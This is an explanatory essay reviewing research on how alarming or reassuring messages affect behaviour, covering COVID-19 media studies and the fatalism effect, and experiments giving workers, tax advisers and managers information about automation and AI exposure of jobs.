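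"The risk is low" may well have been accurate on the day, but people used it to decide what to do over the following month. On 10 March the Fox News host Sean Hannity compared the roughly 30 American deaths so far with the 26 people shot in Chicago over a single weekend. Deaths from a spreading virus can double every few days, while shootings do not. If deaths double every three days, 30 become about 300 in ten days and about 30,000 in a month.

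### Two hosts on the same network

Hannity and Tucker Carlson presented the country's two most popular cable news programmes, one straight after the other. Bursztyn and colleagues compared transcripts from 2019 by computer and found that the two shows covered similar subjects in similar ways. But from late January 2020, Carlson warned viewers that the virus was a serious threat and blamed China for it, while Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February. Hannity then accused Democrats of exploiting the virus, and only in mid-March did he treat it as seriously as Carlson did.

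Both programmes are opinion shows. Many viewers rely on such shows for facts, although Fox has argued in court that viewers should not take them literally. In a later experiment, the team offered regular viewers of Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC $10 or $100 for correctly estimating a figure such as the number of COVID-19 cases, and let them pick a television clip to help. About 75 per cent of the Fox viewers and 60 per cent of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion show over a news programme, and the larger prize made no difference to their choice.

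On 3 April 2020 the researchers asked 1,045 Republican Fox News viewers aged 55 or over when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus. Hannity's viewers reported changing four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. In February the usual changes were washing hands more often and keeping away from other people. Viewers could do either immediately, without money or training, which made it easier to act on an alarming message about the virus than on one about jobs. The answers relied on memory, and people who did not want to change may already have preferred Hannity.

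The team therefore looked at whether counties had more deaths where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's. The simplest comparison held constant Fox's overall popularity, evening viewing habits, age, income, health care and many other factors. Where the gap in Hannity's favour was one standard deviation larger, there were 4 per cent more deaths by 28 March and 9 per cent more by 11 April.

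Counties that favour Hannity might still differ in some way that the data do not capture. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts viewing but should have no other connection with deaths. Suppose that half the households in one area have the television on when Hannity starts, against 40 per cent in another. If Fox News attracts 10 per cent of active sets in both areas, Hannity reaches 5 per cent of households in the first and 4 per cent in the second. If Fox attracts only 2 per cent, the difference is 0.2 percentage points. The habit of watching television at that hour therefore adds most to Hannity's audience where Fox is popular. The instrument multiplies this habit, measured only from sets tuned to other channels, by Fox's popularity, measured only at other hours. The researchers also controlled for each part separately, so the estimate relies only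 on their combination.

By this method, the same difference in audiences led to 26 per cent more deaths by 28 March and 38 per cent more by 4 April. The estimate for 11 April, 33 per cent, was less certain.

The timing is the best evidence that the broadcasts mattered. The two shows differed most in mid-February, and their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later. The effect on cases came roughly two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths another two weeks later. A lasting difference between counties, such as worse hospitals, would not easily produce a gap that opened and narrowed on that schedule.

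The size of the effect is much less certain. For 28 March, the instrumental estimate is more than six times as large as the simple one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that sampling errors in the audience figures shrink the simple estimate, and that the instrument has more influence in older counties, where the virus killed more people. They treat the simple estimate as a plausible lower bound. The instrument could also have changed the audiences of neighbouring Fox shows, so its estimates may reflect more than the difference between Hannity and Carlson. When the researchers left out five states with major outbreaks, including New York and Washington, the instrumental estimates became smaller and only marginally significant.

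The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reassurance on deaths, because counties with more Hannity viewers relative to Carlson viewers were exposed to both more reassurance and less alarm. Hannity's reassurance may have caused deaths, Carlson's warnings may have prevented them, or both. The survey points towards both, since each host's viewers differed from the rest of the Fox audience.

### Fox News and staying at home

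Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, studied the whole network. They used Fox's channel number on each cable system as an instrument for viewership. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and the numbers rarely change. Fox's number was also unrelated to how much local people had stayed at home in January 2020 and to the date of the first local case. The researchers combined the channel numbers with location data from millions of phones.

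An earlier version of *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* estimated that a 10 per cent increase in Fox viewing reduced the share of people staying at home by 1.3 percentage points. The journal version puts the reduction at 0.76 points. For scale, the share of phones that stayed at home all day was 16.5 points higher on 1 April than in January. Results for CNN, which took the virus more seriously, were inconclusive in both versions.

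The researchers used viewing figures from 2015 because the 2020 data covered too few places. This matters less if channel numbers affect viewing in much the same way from year to year, as they did between 2010 and 2015. It is harder to know what about Fox News kept people from staying at home. The broadcasts that spring might have done so, or years of viewing might have made people less willing to trust scientists.

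The timing also makes it harder to treat this as a study of reassurance. Phone data showed no national increase in staying at home before 13 March, and the Fox effect was largest in late March and April. By then the White House was recommending distancing, while the host Laura Ingraham was telling viewers that it did not work. Telling people that the virus is mild lowers the perceived threat, whereas telling them that distancing is useless lowers response efficacy without changing the threat. Simonov and colleagues' estimate probably includes both effects.

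Other studies of Fox News and health have had mixed results on deaths. Bursztyn and colleagues cite two that also used channel positions. One linked Fox viewing to a higher death rate, and the other found an increase that could have been due to chance. Since Carlson and Hannity were on the same network, an average for all of Fox may hide opposite effects of their shows.

### Stressing losses

Once governments had imposed lockdowns, some commentators urged them to scare people into complying. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a mild version of this approach on 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020. Everyone read four recommendations: stay at home, avoid all but necessary shops, wear a mask, and isolate after exposure. Half read that they had much to gain and could protect themselves and others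 by following these steps. The rest read that they had much to lose and could endanger themselves and others by not following them.

| Outcome | Gain message | Loss message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 2.58 | *d* = 0.25 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 7) | About 6.5 | About 6.5 | *d* = 0.03 |
| Share wanting more information | About 75% | About 75% | 1.2 points lower with the loss message |

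The effect on anxiety was similar across countries and three wordings of each message, and it held in all 162 analyses the researchers ran. It was larger than the difference in anxiety between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who had not, though anxiety was fairly low in both groups. The effects on intentions and on wanting information were too small to distinguish from chance.

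Intentions had little room to rise, because the average was already 6.47 out of 7. A loss message might have a larger effect on people who have not yet made up their minds. But views on government restrictions were more spread out, and the message barely changed those either, so the high average intention does not fully explain the small effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fear appeals in general. Both groups read about the same danger and the same four steps, so it compared two phrasings of the same argument. It had no group that read a message without advice or read no message at all. Dorison and colleagues showed that a communicator who already has an audience's attention and a clear recommendation can probably leave out the threatening phrasing without losing anything.

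### Fear and efficacy in surveys

For *Compliance without fear* (2021), Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen surveyed 26,508 people in seven European countries and the United States between 19 March and 16 May 2020. In every country, people who felt more threatened were more likely to take precautions, as were people with more self-efficacy. By comparing the answers of respondents who took part more than once, the researchers found evidence that gains in self-efficacy led to more protective behaviour.

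Among people who felt able to follow the advice, fear made little difference to whether they did. Jørgensen and colleagues concluded that authorities could get people to comply without frightening them, by making the advice easier to follow. *Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark* describes a similar pattern. Feeling personally threatened made less difference among Danes who thought that changing their behaviour worked, who found it little burden, or who trusted institutions.

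Kim Witte's extended parallel process model predicts that a threat will matter most to people who feel capable, because they turn fear into action. Peters and colleagues' six experiments found that pattern, but the COVID-19 surveys found the opposite.

One possible explanation is that capable people were already doing nearly everything the authorities asked, for their neighbours' sake or because it was the rule, so fear could do little to increase their compliance. That would be specific to spring 2020, when the threat was front-page news and everyone got the same advice. A worker deciding whether to retrain has no such rule to follow. If she feels capable of finishing a course but sees no threat to her job, she has little reason to enrol.

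The surveys also cannot show what causes what. As with flood insurance, people may feel able to follow the advice because they have already been following it. Surveying the same people over time rules out explanations based on fixed differences between them, such as temperament, but it does not fully rule out this reverse causation.

### The fatalism experiment

Jesper Akesson and his colleagues tested whether a more alarming fact could make people less careful. They recruited 3,610 people in the United States and Britain for an online experiment that ran from 26 to 29 March 2020. According to the registry entry, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (Akesson, 2020), they randomly assigned participants to see an estimate from either the lower or the upper end of the experts' range for the virus's R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A control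 group saw no estimate.

Participants greatly overestimated R0 at first and only partly corrected their estimates after seeing the experts' figures. Those who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others, which Akesson and his colleagues called the fatalism effect.

People who think a virus is very infectious may differ from others in many ways, so Akesson and his colleagues did not rely on a simple correlation. They used the randomly assigned estimate as an instrument, much as Bursztyn and colleagues used viewing habits, and measured how much the estimates changed beliefs and how much willingness changed with them. This works if the estimate affects willingness only by changing beliefs about infectiousness. It might fail if, for example, a high figure also made some participants suspect that experts exaggerate. The outcome was also a stated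 intention, recorded in the week when many governments were ordering people to stay at home. The registry entry dates from 27 April, a month after the fieldwork, so it does not show that the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the data.

Participants' initial estimates were so high that even the upper figure was probably good news to many of them. The experiment can therefore also be read as evidence that reassuring people who overestimate a danger makes them more willing to act.

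Fatalism can follow from arithmetic as well as from despair. Suppose each contact carries the same independent chance of infection, *p*. The chance of catching the virus over *n* contacts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how this chance changes when someone cuts their contacts from 20 to 10, or to 1.

| Risk per contact | 20 contacts | 10 contacts | 1 contact | Benefit of halving 20 to 10 |
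|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 18% | 2% | 15 points |
| 7% | 77% | 52% | 7% | 25 points |
| 15% | 96% | 80% | 15% | 16 points |
| 30% | 99.9% | 97% | 30% | 3 points |

If each contact carries a 2 per cent risk of infection, cutting contacts from 20 to 10 lowers the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent. If each carries a 30 per cent risk, the same cut lowers the total only from 99.9 to 97 per cent. Someone who believes the risk is 30 per cent would expect to give up ten meetings with friends and almost certainly fall ill anyway.

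The cost-loss rule gives the same answer. Suppose she would pay 1,000 to avoid the illness and values the ten meetings at 100. Cancelling them reduces her loss from illness by about 150 on average at the lower risk, but only 27 at the higher one, so she should cancel at the lower risk and go at the higher one.

The table also shows that alarm can encourage caution. The benefit of halving one's contacts rises as the perceived risk increases from 2 per cent and peaks at about 7 per cent. It falls below its value at 2 per cent only when the perceived risk passes about 16 per cent. The same warning could therefore make a complacent person more careful but discourage someone who is already frightened from taking care.

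The effect also depends on how far people are told to cut their contacts. If each contact carries a 30 per cent risk of infection, going from 20 contacts to 10 barely lowers the total risk, but going from 20 to 1 lowers it by 70 percentage points, compared with 31 points if the risk per contact is 2 per cent. A person who takes the high figure seriously has good reason to shut herself away or to carry on as usual, but little reason to do anything in between. Since most people cannot avoid all contact for long, many would carry on.

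This calculation covers only her own risk. Even if she is going to catch the virus anyway, seeing fewer people while she is infectious protects those people, so a message about protecting others could persuade someone who has correctly given up on protecting herself. Real contacts are also not independent, because most people see the same few colleagues repeatedly. R0 does not directly give anyone's risk per contact, so participants had to infer that risk themselves or reason more loosely that a very infectious virus eventually infects everyone. The looser reasoning has some support in the simplest epidemic model, in which nobody changes their behaviour. In that model, a virus with an R0 of 2 eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population, and one with an R0 of 4 infects about 98 per cent.

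An accounts clerk could reason in the same way about AI. If she expects software to replace a few kinds of clerical work, moving from invoices to payroll may save her job. But that move would gain her almost nothing if she expects nearly all office work to be replaced within three years, and she would need a different trade. A forecast that makes the threat sound total can discourage the modest steps that most workers are able to take.

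### Evidence for and against the effect

Later studies mostly measured fatalism rather than inducing it. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a study of China's zero-COVID policy, summarises several of them. Hayes and Clerk found in 2021 that more fatalistic Americans had weaker intentions to support mitigation after reading a message about it, and Jimenez and colleagues found a similar relationship between fatalism and preventive behaviour. Akesson and his colleagues also reported that fatalistic people were less hopeful and optimistic, so emotion probably matters as well as calculation. These associations are consistent with the fatalism effect, but they do not show that more alarming figures cause fatalism.

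Surveys of worry suggest that in the spring of 2020 greater perceived danger usually went with more caution, and that fatalism was the exception. *COVID-19 risk perception and public compliance with preventive measures* reports that people in the Middle East and North Africa who were more concerned about catching the virus complied more with precautions, and that compliance dropped markedly among those who had already had it. Jørgensen and colleagues' finding about threat agrees with this. Neither result contradicts the experiment outright, because worrying about infection differs from believing that the virus is extremely infectious. A person may worry precisely because she thinks she can still avoid it.

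A South Korean survey of about 800 people examined fatalism as a defensive response of the kind Witte's model predicts. *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors* reports that only perceived severity and self-efficacy had a clear link to fatalism, and that all the factors together explained just 3 per cent of the differences in fatalism between people. Most respondents took easy, common precautions whatever they believed about their chances. More than 90 per cent often or always wore masks and washed their hands, and about 82 per cent had often or always postponed or cancelled social events.

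## Workers told how much of their own job could be automated

Economists have run experiments with workers that resemble the COVID-19 experiment on fatalism. They ask people how exposed their jobs are to automation, give a randomly chosen group a figure to compare with their guess, and then ask everyone about their plans. German workers mostly underestimated their jobs' exposure, so for them the figure was an alarming message, whereas people in the COVID-19 experiment had mostly overestimated how infectious the virus was.

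### A personal score for German workers

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports an online survey of 3,012 employed people, conducted in May and June 2022. Each respondent picked an occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what share of its core tasks machines could do. A randomly chosen group then saw the official figure for that occupation, in a sentence and a chart. The control group saw no figure. Both groups answered the same questions about their prospects and plans.

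The figure came from the Job-Futuromat, a website run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Experts judge whether a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do each of an occupation's core tasks entirely by itself. The occupation's automatability is the share of core tasks that machines could do, so an occupation with six such tasks out of eight scores 75 per cent. Scores in the survey ranged from zero for social workers to 100 per cent for administrative employees, with an average of 51 per cent.

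An automatability score estimates how much of a job could be automated, not the chance that a worker will lose it. The calculation assumes that workers spend equal time on every core task, and it leaves out whether a machine would be cheaper than a clerk or whether her firm would find her other work. The clerk therefore can't use the score in the cost-loss rule, which requires a probability. The score is still worth knowing, because earlier research found that it helps predict how employment in an occupation will grow.

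About 68 per cent of respondents guessed too low, 21 per cent guessed too high, and 11 per cent came within five percentage points of their occupation's score. The largest errors were in occupations that scored 50 per cent or more, where the median guess was 30 per cent and the median score was 75. In the other occupations, the median guess was not much lower, at 20 per cent, but the median score was only 25.

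The table shows how the score changed people's answers. Further training here means a course of at least 120 hours within two years, usually for the worker's current job, and retraining means preparing for a different occupation.

| Outcome | Control group average | Effect on all workers | Effect in highly automatable jobs | Effect in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own core tasks thought automatable | 26.8% | +5.1 points | +12.9 points | −2.4 points |
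| Concern about own working future | – | +0.10 SD | +0.16 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Likelihood of further training | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Likelihood of retraining | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Share of pay they would give up while training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points | −0.1 points |

Across all workers, concern rose by 9.7 per cent of a standard deviation. Relative to the control group's averages, the stated likelihood of further training rose by 5.8 per cent and that of retraining by 12.5 per cent. Nearly all of the rise in the likelihood of further training came from people in highly automatable jobs. Their increase remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, but the difference between them and other workers did not, so that difference could be due to chance.

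The 4.6-point increase is about 0.15 standard deviations, judging from the paper's standard errors. Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost exactly the same effect size for fear appeals in samples from the general population.

Workers in highly automatable jobs also seem to have understood what the score meant. After seeing it, they agreed more strongly that technology would replace many of their tasks and that their job would no longer exist in a few years. But they were no less likely to say their risk of unemployment was low. Perhaps they expected to move into other work, which would also explain why retraining gained more than further training.

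### From plans to courses

The control group put its chance of taking a course of 120 hours or more within two years at 41 per cent. That is probably optimistic, since 37 per cent of respondents in the same survey had never taken any further training, and company courses in Germany last 29 hours on average. A rise in this self-reported chance is therefore weak evidence that more people will enrol.

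The survey's one small test of behaviour came at the end, when the researchers offered everyone information about courses, funding and providers. Overall, 38.6 per cent accepted, and workers who had seen their score accepted no more often than the control group. Lergetporer and colleagues take the low demand as a sign that people did not feel uninformed about training, and some respondents may just have wanted to finish the survey. But accepting took only one click, so if seeing the score had made workers serious about training, more of them should have accepted.

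When the researchers asked workers which occupation they would retrain for, those who had seen their own score chose occupations just as automatable as the control group's choices. In the control group, people in highly automatable jobs picked occupations with an average score of 49 per cent. An accounts clerk who learns only her own score may therefore move to another job that is about half automatable, so a message that also gave the scores of jobs she might move to would help her more.

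Most respondents (77 per cent) already agreed that training was useful for keeping pace with structural change. Asked what kept them from taking part, 45.4 per cent named money, 45.0 per cent a lack of support from their employer and 35.2 per cent a lack of time. Almost 40 per cent did not want courses offered by the Federal Employment Agency. Seeing an automation score changed none of these answers, which is unsurprising because a score does not give workers money or time for training.

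Money was a barrier even though the agency can pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on the size of the firm. Some people may not have known this, or may have been thinking of lost wages, since just over half of the control group would not give up any pay to train. People can also agree that training is useful in general without believing that a particular course leads to a job, and the score gave them no information about that. A message to managers might do more to increase employers' support than one to their staff, and researchers have shown employers such scores too.

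People's first guesses about how much of their occupation could be automated suggest that a very high figure could discourage some kinds of preparation. People who guessed a higher share said they were more likely to take further training, but only up to about 50 per cent, after which the likelihood fell. The stated likelihood of retraining kept rising as the guesses increased. The pattern for further training, though not for retraining, resembles the fatalism effect, but it is only a correlation.

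### Why American workers did not plan to retrain

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35 per cent. Half of them then saw their own answer beside the average that people in similar jobs had given in 2020. Some read that this figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people like themselves, but the stated source made little difference.

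Telling workers how much of their job could be automated changed their politics more than their career plans. For every 100 percentage points by which the figure exceeded a worker's own guess, support for redistribution, such as higher taxes and more generous benefits, was 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the stated likelihood of belonging to a union was 6.6 points higher. Intentions to retrain or change occupation hardly changed, even among workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their guess.

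The experiment indicates that fear of automation may not be what leads people to plan to retrain, change occupation or join a union. A simple survey would have suggested that it is, because people in the control group who feared automation more were much more likely to have such plans. On a combined measure of these plans, the most fearful scored about one standard deviation above the least fearful. But someone in an insecure job, for example, may fear automation and also want to leave for other reasons. The same doubt applies to the surveys that linked threat to evacuation or to precautions against COVID-19.

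Several differences could explain why the German workers responded and the Americans did not. German workers in highly automatable jobs mostly received bad news, whereas only about 55 per cent of the Americans saw a figure above their guess. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Golin and Rauh allowed for the size and direction of the gap. Chance is not a very convincing explanation either. In Germany, seeing a score typically about 45 points above their guess raised workers' training plans by 0.15 standard deviations, whereas in the United States the margin of error reaches only 0.17 on the combined measure, even for a gap of 100 points.

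The content of the figures probably mattered more. The Job-Futuromat score concerns tasks that machines can do today, and a worker who hears that her tasks are automatable may well think of learning others. The American figure was an average of other people's fears about the next ten years and didn't show which skills would lose their value. Workers facing a threat that distant have plenty of time to put off a course. The Germans also stated their plans for the next two years, while the Americans stated theirs for the next ten. Differences between the countries in who pays for training may have contributed, but neither experiment tested this.

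Joining a union may also be a reasonable way to prepare. If the union can negotiate notice periods, severance pay or employer-paid retraining, members lose less if they lose their jobs, and membership costs far less than a year of evening classes. A researcher who counted only courses would not record joining a union as preparation.

### Telling people that jobs have not disappeared

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested a reassuring message. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only about a quarter worried about losing their own job to it within five years.

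One randomly chosen group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of robots in 17 rich countries that found no fall in hours worked. Most of those who rated the information found it trustworthy.

Worry about overall unemployment fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. Worry about losing one's own job fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. On average, people's willingness to take further training did not detectably change, nor did their willingness to accept lower pay or switch occupation if they became unemployed. The researchers contacted the American participants again four weeks later but could not establish whether the effect on worry had lasted, possibly because something else had influenced the control group in the meantime.

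People worried less after the message and were just as willing to train, but the message mainly changed what they thought about the economy. Worry about the economy was almost unrelated to worry about one's own job, with a correlation below 0.1, and in protection motivation theory people prepare because of threats to themselves. A clerk who learns that robots have not reduced total employment may still expect to lose her own job, and so have as much reason to train as before. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether reassuring workers about their own prospects, with a message such as "most accountants will come through this", makes them less likely to prepare.

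The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Each group had around 1,300 people, enough to detect a change of 0.15 standard deviations fairly reliably. If only half of the change in worry had carried over into willingness to train, the experiment would probably not have detected it. The answers were also only stated intentions.

The other experiments offer a little more evidence about the effect of good news. In Germany, workers in less automatable jobs lowered their estimate of their own exposure by 2.4 points after seeing the score. Their training plans stayed the same, but the change was too small to expect much effect. The American experiment is a better test because some workers learned that others in similar jobs were far less afraid than they were. The workers who learned this did not cut back their plans to retrain either.

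Good news did affect what some people wanted from government. Americans whose figure was at least 50 points below their guess supported public spending on adult training and income support less, by about 0.25 standard deviations. In Arntz and colleagues' experiment, people who already expected technology to make human work more valuable wanted less government help after reading the reassuring text, although people with neutral expectations wanted somewhat more. Reassurance may therefore harm public preparation more than private plans, if voters who feel safe stop asking for programmes that other workers need. This is only a possibility, because none of these experiments measured how people voted.

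### Expert estimates and the use of ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, measured what workers did after seeing expert judgements of how much time ChatGPT could save in their jobs. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and teachers, to take a survey, and about 18,000 completed it. Each worker judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needed for each of six tasks from their occupation. A randomly chosen group then saw expert judgements of the same tasks beside their own, with a short explanation. Two weeks later, the researchers asked workers about their use of ChatGPT.

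This message could be alarming or reassuring, since a tool that halves the time a task takes may help a clerk or reduce the need for her. Workers could respond at once by trying ChatGPT, because a basic version was free. Seeing the expert judgements narrowed the gap between workers' beliefs and the experts' by 15 per cent, and more than half of that effect remained after two weeks. But the workers who saw them had not used ChatGPT any more than the control group had.

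The experiment changed beliefs only slightly, and people who thought more highly of ChatGPT were only somewhat more likely to use it. If that relationship was causal, the experiment would have changed use by far less than its margin of error, so the result doesn't rule out that beliefs affect use. It is better evidence that a short message like this has little practical effect than that better-informed workers would never change their habits.

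In the Danish survey, 55 per cent of the control group signed up for an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their own job, but only 18 per cent opened it. Counting only sign-ups would have shown about three times as much interest as people acted on.

The published version of the study, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, examines people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not intend to use it. Of these, 42 per cent said they needed training and 36 per cent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9 per cent cited fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. As in Germany, the obstacles were mostly ones an employer could remove. Women were more likely than men to say they needed training. They also moved more than twice as far as men towards the experts' judgements and became more likely to say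 they would use ChatGPT, but their use did not rise detectably.

Danish employers have since removed some of these barriers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that most employers in these occupations encouraged the use of chatbots. Many had introduced their own, and training was common. Workers used chatbots more where firms had made these investments. This may be partly because firms that invest have keener staff, but the contrast with the expert judgements is still striking.

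### Trials with newer systems

All of these experiments predate the strongest current AI systems. Arntz and colleagues ran theirs in 2019. The Job-Futuromat scores shown to German workers also described the technology of 2019, and the survey ended months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Danish experts based their judgements on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Someone whose job had a low score in 2022 may now have much more reason to prepare, and workers may have revised their own guesses since then. The barriers they named have probably changed less, because fees and working hours don't depend on what AI can do.

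In December 2025, Betai and Chen registered a trial, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, to compare alarming and reassuring messages about AI. They planned to recruit about 3,500 to 4,000 online workers and freelancers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. Some would read about AI disrupting jobs, some about the opportunities it creates, and some would get a practical lesson in using it. Other groups would read about bias, privacy or international competition, and a control group would get no such material. The outcomes are again intentions rather than behavior, and include willingness to learn new skills and the time people plan to spend on it. If the lesson raises these more than the warning does, that would support the view that people need confidence in their ability to adapt more than they need fear.

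*Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes a planned trial of 3,000 undergraduates at a large American state university. Half will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by their exposure to generative AI and talk to a chatbot about the technology's effects. The others will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and talk to an ordinary careers chatbot. The researchers will link the students' answers to their courses, majors and graduation records, and later to their employment.

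Neither registry entry contains results, and the student trial runs until 2036. Its planned sample is large enough to detect effects of about 0.07 standard deviations, half the size of the effect on training plans among German workers in highly automatable jobs. Students can also change direction more easily than workers with mortgages, because many have yet to choose a major and are already paying for courses. If information about AI can change what people do as well as what they say, the effect should be easier to see among students.

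## Employers and managers told about automation

German and Danish workers named several obstacles that only their employers could remove, such as a lack of support for training and rules against using ChatGPT. Employers also hear messages about automation, and they decide whether workers are trained, given a pay rise or dismissed. Researchers have tested such messages and scenarios on people who make or influence these decisions in Germany, the United States, Britain and Switzerland. Some planned more training, while others planned to hire fewer people or offer fewer training places.

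### German tax advisers and their clerks

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) invited all of Germany's registered tax advisers to take a survey between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed 1,736 responses in *Beliefs about Bots*. Three-quarters were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. Most could therefore decide for themselves what training and software to buy, and would keep any extra profit. Their clerks do bookkeeping, payroll and VAT returns, much like the accounts clerk who hears that AI will take her job.

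Respondents first estimated the share of core tasks that machines could do in each of four occupations. Randomly chosen groups then saw some or all of the official Job-Futuromat scores beside their own estimates, while a control group saw only its own estimates. The scores were 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors.

Among respondents, 99.3 per cent had guessed too low for clerks and 97.7 per cent for advisers. The figure for clerks is less striking because any answer below 100 counted as too low. People who saw all four scores raised their estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 for advisers. The table shows how a change in beliefs of that size affected their plans.

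| Outcome | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| See automation as an opportunity | 72% | +5.4 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| Planned hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear change |
| Planned dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear change |

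Training plans rose about as much as they did among German workers in highly automatable jobs. Respondents also became more likely to expect new tasks, such as writing instructions for AI systems and working with legal software, and they may have wanted to train people for these tasks.

Expected profit growth rose by 2.6 points, far more than expected wage growth. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, so a firm with more productive clerks can serve more clients but cannot easily charge each one more. Respondents expected revenue per hour of a clerk's work to grow by an extra 7.3 points, about twice the increase for advisers, but they evidently did not plan to pass much of this on to clerks.

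Owners had reasons to keep hiring clerks even though machines could do all of their tasks. Clerks were scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. Some respondents also said that clients want confidentiality and a person to talk to, and may bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox. Accounting software could already support most of a clerk's core tasks before the latest AI systems, so owners knew from experience that a high score did not necessarily mean fewer clerks.

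The dismissal figures are harder to trust. Planning to dismiss almost a quarter of staff within three years makes little sense during a labour shortage, so some respondents may have counted people they expected to retire or resign. The experiment could have missed a small change because the answers were so noisy.

### Whether the owners acted on their plans

Brüll and colleagues also matched respondents to job advertisements collected by Germany's largest vacancy aggregator. Only 1.3 per cent of firms in the comparison group advertised a job between April and August 2025. The change in beliefs raised this share by an estimated 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.19 to +0.50. They concluded that even moderate effects were unlikely. However, relative to the comparison group's 1.3 per cent, the range runs from about 15 per cent fewer firms advertising to 38 per cent more.

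The small number of advertisements also suggests that the check missed most of the firms' recruiting. A firm with nine employees that plans new hires equal to 13.6 per cent of its staff over three years will take on about one person. If such hires are spread evenly, more than one firm in ten should recruit in any four-month period. The advertisements give no sign that firms cut their hiring, but they are weak evidence that hiring stayed the same.

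There is somewhat better evidence that plans to adopt AI lead to action. The researchers offered a link to an information page to respondents who had not heard of AI tools for tax work. About 81 per cent of the control group clicked on it, and the change in beliefs raised this by 2.4 percentage points. Clicking a link is only a small step, but in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) gave randomly chosen German firms information about AI's productivity gains or about how many firms in their industry used it. A year later, the resulting changes in belief had made firms more likely to adopt AI if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

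Most of the tax advisers ran their own firms, so they too may well carry out their plans to adopt AI. Their training plans are less certain, because neither study reports whether any clerk took a course.

### Managers who watched a video about lost jobs

A more frightening message affected managers in larger organisations very differently. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, each about two minutes long, on 24 and 25 November 2025. The control video described AI companies and their products. The productivity video gave examples such as programmers finishing tasks 56 per cent faster with AI.

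The narrator of the displacement video said that AI could automate more than half the tasks in 46 per cent of occupations and that 300 million jobs worldwide were exposed. The narrator also cited a forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of America's white-collar jobs. The video ended with a warning that adopting AI could put members of the viewer's team out of work.

Managers who watched the displacement video scored lower than the control group on intentions to adopt AI (by 0.43 standard deviations), willingness to argue for it at work (0.46) and staffing intentions (0.21). The productivity video had almost no effect on average. It raised willingness to argue for AI by 0.11, but this estimate shrank when the researchers adjusted for other differences between managers. More than 70 per cent of the managers already viewed AI favourably, so the video probably contained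 little they did not already believe. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, it raised willingness to argue for it by about 0.2.

If the control group's scores followed a bell curve, 50 of every 100 managers would score below the average. If the displacement video lowers everyone's score by 0.43 standard deviations, about 67 would score below that average, and a drop of 0.21 would put about 58 below it. The real scores were skewed, so these shares are approximate, and they don't mean that 67 managers in 100 rejected AI.

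When asked how likely they were to adopt new AI technologies, managers in the control group averaged 3.14 on a scale where 2 meant "slightly likely" and 3 meant "moderately likely". A drop of 0.43 standard deviations would lower that average to about 2.6. On headcount for the most common job in their team, the control group averaged 3.55, where 3 meant no change. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average to about 3.4. On average, then, managers who watched the displacement video probably still wanted to add staff in that job, but fewer than the control group did.

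The evidence on staffing is also weaker than the evidence on AI. The survey asked how managers would change headcount if they had the authority, so their answers partly reflect what they wished they could do. Most of the effect came from American managers (0.33, compared with 0.08 in Britain), although the gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for other differences. The video had no effect on whether managers would argue for hiring or against layoffs at a planning meeting.

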